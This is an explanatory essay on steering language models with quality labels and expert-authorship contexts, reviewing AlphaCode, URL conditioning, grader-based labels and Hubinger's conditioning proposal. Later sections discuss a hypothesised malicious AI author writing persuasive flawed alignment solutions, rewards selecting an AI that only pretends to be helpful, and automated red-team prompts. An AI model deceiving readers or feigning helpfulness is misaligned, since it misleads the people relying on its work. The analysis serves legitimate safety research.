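Programming contests provide a better grader, because their organizers run every program against hidden tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used the results to train a model on failed attempts as well as correct ones. Their training set had 13,328 problems with an average of about 920 human submissions each, and only about 36% of the submissions were correct. During training, they put "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION" above the problem description to label each submission. When AlphaCode generated programs, they always used the "CORRECT SOLUTION" tag.

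AlphaCode wrote a large number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the description, and submitted ten of the rest. The table shows the share of problems that a version with 1 billion parameters solved before and after the researchers added the tags:

| Programs written per problem | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
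| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1 million | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The gain shrinks as the number of programs grows, and the margins of error overlap in the last two rows. This makes sense if the tag mainly raises the share of good programs, because with a million attempts the untagged model finds most of the same solutions. The tag may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers seem to have added a second training task in the same step, in which the model predicted whether a submission was correct.

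Li and colleagues also changed the tag given to a model they had already trained. Asking for an incorrect solution lowered the share of problems solved with ten submissions, but not the share solved when every generated program counted. They suggest that the "incorrect" tag may produce more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. Many incorrect human submissions probably fail this way, since contestants usually try the examples before submitting.

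Leaving the tag out made no significant difference to either measure. This is a little surprising, because most of the training submissions were wrong, and you might expect a model without a tag to imitate the mix of correct and incorrect code. But under both measures, a problem is solved if a single submission works, so a moderate change in how often the model writes correct code can go undetected. Comparing pass@1 would be more informative.

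### Labels that don't rate anything

Gao and colleagues found that labels can help even when nobody has graded the text. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model didn't learn to predict the domains. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

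A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the method also improved the scores of models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it helped on three different collections of web text.

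The last phase was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without one.

The scores above come from prompts with no address, so the addresses must have helped the model learn during training. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, at 56.7%. The model therefore needed only a label showing which documents came from the same place, not information about which websites were reliable. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned by itself which sources were useful, or may just have organized the material better.

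When someone uses the model, though, the choice of address matters. The researchers tested two real addresses on four sets of questions, without any worked examples in the prompt. One was an imageboard known for offensive posts and the other was a trivia site:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
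| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The addresses don't have to be real. The researchers invented one to suit each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz. When the prompt also included five worked examples, these addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, and they made almost no difference to the ordinary model. The gain may be this small because the examples had already shown the model what kind of document it was continuing. If so, a label helps most when the rest of the context reveals little about the document.

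### Grades from another language model

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to quality labels and used them to train much larger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, scored each training document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. It then gave an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers turned the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put either the label or the critique before the document.

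Their main model had 7.5 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained it from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labeled only a collection of mathematics and code, which made up about 22% of the training text. In another, they did the same with a model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens. The baseline saw the same text without labels, and the researchers tested it with the same labels in the prompt:

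| | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary training | 32.8% | 50.2% | 42.2% | 43.1% |
| From scratch, labels | 37.7% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| Partly trained, ordinary training | 37.2% | 52.5% | 39.6% | 46.8% |
| Partly trained, labels | 50.5% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 53.1% |

MBPP is another set of short Python problems, and MATH consists of competition mathematics. These gains are large given that the training method is otherwise unchanged. In the experiments on specialized mathematics and code, the models trained with quality labels reached a given score with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading.

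Unlike the web addresses, these labels helped only when they were in the prompt. Without a label, the partly trained model averaged 46.8%, the same as the ordinary model. So the improvement seems to come from asking for a certain kind of text rather than from learning more during training.

Critiques did somewhat better than labels, with an average of 55.7% and a HumanEval score of 54.9%. For each model, the researchers tried 50 critiques in the prompt, ranging from lavish praise to condemnation, and reported results with the one that worked best. This procedure also raised the ordinary model's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 46.0%, so about half of the apparent gain from critiques on that test did not require training on them.

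The method also worked on models trained on far more data. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained it further on code. It reached 65.8% on HumanEval with labels and 55.2% without. After 18 trillion tokens, labels still added 10.3 points on HumanEval but lowered the MBPP score by 4.7 points.

At 18 trillion tokens, labels reduced the drop in the model's MATH score but did not prevent it. The model scored 77.6% before further training, 69.6% after further training with labels, and 66.1% after ordinary further training.

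When models were post-trained on example answers, labels raised the average by just 0.8 to 1.7 points. Developers have usually removed most of the poor examples from such data already, which leaves smaller differences in quality for the labels to mark.

Cui and colleagues also compared labeling lower-grade text with deleting it, using text about mathematics. Training on only the top grade eventually made the model worse, probably because it saw the same documents too many times. Adding the second and third grades, with their labels, helped throughout. This is the opposite of what Korbak and colleagues found for code, but it doesn't show that a model benefits from very poor text, because the comparison left out the two lowest grades.

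### What the grader measures

The "high" label usually didn't produce the best code, though it should have if the labels accurately described quality. The table shows the results after Cui and colleagues trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model further on one collection of mathematics or one of code and then changed only the label in the prompt. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
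|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 35.2% | 37.5% | 40.1% |
| Low | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.5% | 58.5% |
| Medium-low | 48.5% | 43.5% | 44.8% | 60.6% |
| Medium | 52.1% | 45.1% | 42.0% | 59.6% |
| Medium-high | 49.1% | 49.0% | 43.2% | 56.6% |
| High | 49.4% | 48.5% | 36.0% | 50.3% |

The labels worked roughly as intended in mathematics. In code, the "high" label led to worse results than "low" on both tests, and slightly worse results than no label on HumanEval.

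This is probably because the grader read the code without running it and used criteria meant for educational prose. One critique that the researchers wrote to represent the lowest grade includes the objection "It is a code snippet, not a written pre-training document", so a correct function could get a low grade just for being code. Only about 3.5% of the code got the top grade, and the researchers describe that code as templated and narrow in style. With the "high" label, the model's MBPP programs were about 60% longer than with "medium-low", and they more often failed because they relied on libraries that weren't installed.

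Cui and colleagues report gains for whichever label scored best on the tests, which a user wouldn't know in advance. Asking for "high" would still have raised the average in the general experiment from 46.8% to 51.7%, but the HumanEval score would have been 42.8%, not 50.5%.

Some of the benefit on code may be unrelated to quality. In the general experiment, all five labels raised the MBPP score by at least 7 points once the prompt included the function's header, and "low" did as well as any other label. Only the mathematics and code collection had labels, so any label identified a document as coming from that collection, and it may have helped by indicating the source, as a web address does.

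Style and subject also affect another common grader of web pages, a classifier trained to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether this classifier's scores measure quality. They reasoned that clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. This prediction held when they varied the proportion of clean and dirty documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. They conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject. Their study was about filtering, but a label based on the same score would measure the same thing.

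Running the code, as the AlphaCode team did, avoids most of this problem. This is harder for ordinary files on GitHub, which often have no tests and need the rest of a project to run. Even contest tests miss some mistakes. When Li and colleagues examined 50 AlphaCode programs that had passed, 4% were wrong and another 42% were too slow.

### A good label on a bad file

The results so far come mostly from prompts without bad code. To counteract quality matching, a label would have to work even when the rest of the prompt contradicts it. Whether it can depends partly on what the label describes.

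In the worked example with careful and careless programmers, suppose a grader gives the label "high" to 90% of careful authors' files and 10% of careless authors' files. The label then multiplies the odds that the author is careful by nine. Now suppose that another grader judges each *function* separately and marks 95% of correct functions and 5% of buggy ones as "good". The predicted bug rates for the next function are:

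| Context | No label | "High" label on the file | "Good" label on the next function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier functions | 14% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Three correct functions | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Three buggy functions | 49.8% | 48.4% | 5.0% |

The label on the file cuts the bug rate by more than half when there is no other evidence. It does almost nothing after three bugs, like the comment "write correct code" in the original example. The label on the next function helps in every row because it describes the code the model is about to write. Even so, the model writes about 13 times as many bugs after buggy functions as after correct ones.

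The calculation assumes that the file's grade doesn't depend on the particular bugs in the context. A grader that noticed them would rarely label a file with three bugs "high", so the model would have few training examples of how a file with both that label and those bugs continues. It might then follow either the label or the code. Developers could add examples in which good code follows bad, much as researchers have trained models on planted wrong answers.

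Korbak and colleagues came closest to testing such a conflict. They had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to draw out offensive text, personal details or badly formatted code. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT used the most successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. The labeled and filtered models resisted these prompts best overall, and the labeled models scored up to ten times better than ordinary models on offensive text and personal details. But the prompts kept getting more effective, with no sign of leveling off.

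This suggests that labels can make a model less sensitive to a bad context without making it immune. The evidence about buggy code is only indirect, because the code grader measured formatting and the prompts didn't have to contain bugs. Filtered models resisted bad contexts about as well, so labels may have no advantage over filtering.

In one case, a label did override part of the context and made the results worse. MBPP prompts include a test that calls the required function by name. Cui and colleagues found that their model gave the function a different name in 58.3% of its programs with the "high" label, compared with 3.9% without a label. For example, when the test called `find_Volume`, the model named the function `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. The new name is more descriptive, but the program fails because the test calls a function that doesn't exist. The score fell from 49.6%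 to 21.8%, so the researchers added the function's header to the prompt for their other MBPP results. The four other labels also lowered the score, so the drop was probably caused by the labeled collection's style rather than by asking for high quality.

None of these experiments repeats the Codex design with labels. To do that, researchers could train a model on code with quality labels based on tests, then give it new problems after either correct or buggy examples. They would need to run each case with the best label, the worst label and no label, and to try the label in two positions, at the top of the file and directly before the new function. The best label would override quality matching only if it closed the gap between scores after correct examples and scores after buggy ones. If it raised both scores equally, it would be useful, but the model would still be matching the quality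 of its prompt.

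## Conditioning a predictive model on expert authorship

Prompting a model with a quality label can only get it to produce text like the better examples in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get work that nobody has written yet. They propose treating a pretrained model as a predictor of text, giving it a context in which capable people would plausibly have done the work, and letting it predict what those people wrote. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but they mean the method to apply to any task of similar difficulty.

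### Contexts that imply good work

Text-davinci-003, a post-trained version of GPT-3.5, illustrates how attributing a text to experts can change what a model writes. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, since an article with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", which attributes it to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution.

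The printed sample ends before any solution appears, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The longer title worked on a post-trained model but didn't seem to work on davinci, a base model, which is the kind of model the proposal is mainly about.

Other contexts are more ambitious. A user might ask for a post from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, as it will look in 2050, so the model has to predict decades of progress. Or the context might describe a nuclear war that halts AI development but leaves enough safety researchers alive to carry on for years. In the most modest version, the model predicts a single real researcher who is always in a good mood and well rested. People's best and worst days differ a lot, so a long run of good days could be valuable even though the work would stay within the researcher's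 abilities.

Prompting with future dates may not work on ordinary models. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The answers were erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. They tentatively concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction. If so, asking for research from 2050 produces what somebody today would write under that date.

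In all these contexts, the user can choose what the model observes but not the facts behind it. This matters for quality because a prompt can't specify that the author is an expert, only that the document contains things experts' documents tend to contain.

### The human ceiling

Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning could get a model to do any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, "say e.g. five years". The model must also be capable of the task. No human could plausibly have written work beyond that level, so they don't offer the method as a way to control AI systems of unlimited ability.

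This ceiling is higher than the best work in the training data. There is no particular reason a model trained only to imitate certain people would surpass them, but a predictor might extrapolate to researchers who never existed if the context implies them. In the earlier example of careful and careless programmers, no context could make the model write better code than the best author in the mixture wrote. The proposal needs a model that can extrapolate beyond the mixture, which the researchers argue is possible but have not tested.

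### The likely author

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post that Hubinger supervised, describes a generative model as returning worlds that satisfy a condition, weighted by how likely they are. Most worlds that contain a report on AI safety contain an ordinary one, so a prompt that only sets up such a report will usually get ordinary research, even from a model that could do better.

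Suppose one report in 1,000 contains an important result. A cue that is ten times as common in those reports as in the others raises the chance of getting one to about 1%. To reach 50%, the cue must be about 1,000 times as common.

Names, dates and titles are seldom that informative. An expert's argument could be, but the person writing the prompt may not be able to write it, and someone who can write the first five pages of a breakthrough needs a model less to write the rest.

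Users can partly work around this. Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it, so a user could generate many openings and keep the best. A user could also start from a real expert's unfinished paper, though this only works for problems an expert has already begun to solve.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding corroboration to the prompt, because a book titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' joke. The prompt could rule out the joke by showing that the book was still online on other dates and by including news coverage, signed testimonials and detailed technical analysis by other people. But someone has to write all this material. Testimonials are easy to invent and, like other extravagant praise, may suggest fiction. Writing a convincing technical analysis of a result that doesn't exist yet takes much of the expertise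 the user was missing.

They also suggest training on documents tagged with their true dates and web addresses, so that a user could request a post from a reliable site with less effort. However, an address indicates what a site usually publishes, and even a good research forum publishes few breakthroughs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding invented addresses to a prompt also helped little once the prompt included worked examples.

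Even a convincing opening may not be enough for a long piece of work. The opening stays the same while the draft grows, and every visible mistake in the draft is evidence that an expert didn't write it. Once a few mistakes outweigh the opening, errors could accumulate as they did in the running-sum experiment. This risk is higher when the imagined expert is better than the model, because the model will eventually reach a step it can't predict correctly.

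Hubinger and colleagues raise the related problem that a model may identify a draft as its own. Whatever the model writes next is then what it would have written, so almost any continuation is a valid prediction and nothing favors a good one.

### When excellent text suggests an AI author

Asking for unusually good text can make an AI the most likely author, which is the difficulty most directly related to quality. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 would have come from outstanding humans, but a sufficiently strong one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer.

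The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems write 1% of the documents in some field:

| Quality of the document | Share of human documents this good | Share of AI documents this good | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Exceptional | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Almost beyond human ability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

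The researchers found a small sign of such inferences in text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model. It wrote a bland article on the future of AI and credited "an AI writer" at the end. When they asked for the author directly after the title, it gave the name Sophia instead. Post-training may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI, so this is weak evidence about base models.

Their main worry is safety. If the most likely author of a brilliant solution is an AI with harmful aims, the model will predict what that AI would write, which might be a flawed solution designed to persuade its readers. A mediocre AI author would also be a problem, because a model that attributes its draft to a mediocre chatbot will probably continue it at that chatbot's level.

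One proposed way to make an AI author less likely is to describe a world where advanced AI is improbable, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This works only up to a point, because a sufficiently improbable story makes it more likely that a capable AI already exists in secret and faked the evidence. Training only on older text would reduce this risk but leave out recent research.

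Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be very reliable, and a human author might still repeat what an AI told them.

Another option is to divide the research into short projects and run them separately, since a modest advance within a few months is easier to attribute to people. Fresh contexts would also stop mistakes from accumulating. But Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding the results of one run into the next, because a year of research appearing overnight is itself suspicious. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* also notes that research introduced from the future can make a malicious AI the most likely explanation. Without passing results between runs, projects can't build on one another, which most difficult research requires.

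The simplest response is to try contexts in order from the most to the least plausible, measure the quality of the work each one produces, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, less plausible contexts add risk without improving the work.

### Which responses need a pure predictor

The story about chip factories works only if the model treats its context as evidence of where a document came from. An assistant may instead treat the story as part of the user's request and still answer as the same assistant. Dates, addresses and filtered training data also depend on this inference, at least when they are used to choose the author.

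Measuring the results and stopping when they no longer improve makes sense for any model. The researchers also consider asking for a proof that a computer can check, which makes sense for any model too, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But they doubt that this would help much, since people can't formally verify most of the work they want from AI.

Hubinger and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helps in two ways. It makes the text more likely to seem written by a careful author, and it gives the model more computation by splitting the problem into easier parts. Only the first effect requires the model to be a predictor.

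Post-training might leave the model a predictor and just select a condition that would be hard to put in a prompt, such as "text that people rate highly". The background section's formula for ideal reward training has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the starting point and the reward as evidence. The researchers consider it plausible but uncertain that real training works this way. Even if it does, they point out, the same rewards could select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful", and developers wouldn't know which one they had.

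### Post-training and the default level of quality

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected fine-tuning mostly to direct abilities that pretraining had already created. As of late 2026, post-training does much of what they wanted the context to do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

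Pretraining loss, the average penalty for predicting text badly, doesn't depend on later training, so comparing models with similar losses gives a rough idea of what that training adds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news article about Kaplan's post.

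GPT-4.5 was thus the best predictor of the three. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points, but o3 beat GPT-4o by 22. These figures probably understate the total effect of post-training, because GPT-4o had already been through some. However, o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so part of its lead comes from extra computation on each question.

Open models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. The reasoning models' capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models.

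Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. This may be true even if post-training determines how much of that intelligence users see by default. If both are true, some of o3's extra performance was already latent in a base model like GPT-4o's.

Hubinger and colleagues list as an open problem whether, for everything a model can do after training on human feedback, there is a prompt that gets the base model to do the same. If there is, conditioning could in principle match that kind of post-training, but users would still have to find the prompts.

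The proposal now has little to offer for tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct program whether or not a likely author would have written it, so the abilities of ordinary authors, or even of the best human ones, no longer limit the model in the same way. The quality of research, however, is often hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that this may not be true of hard-to-check tasks. For research, supplying expert examples and correcting a draft before the model continues it may still help, though this is an inference from the proposal and not a tested result.

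Pretrained models' predictions are also improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Without post-training, better prediction could widen the gap between the best work a model can produce and what it produces by default, as may have happened in the larger Codex models.

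The original safety argument for conditioning has held up better than the performance argument. Hubinger and colleagues preferred a predictor partly because they thought its aims would be easier to understand than an agent's. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which could carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. With current methods, a developer who avoided reinforcement learning for this reason would probably lose at least some of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.
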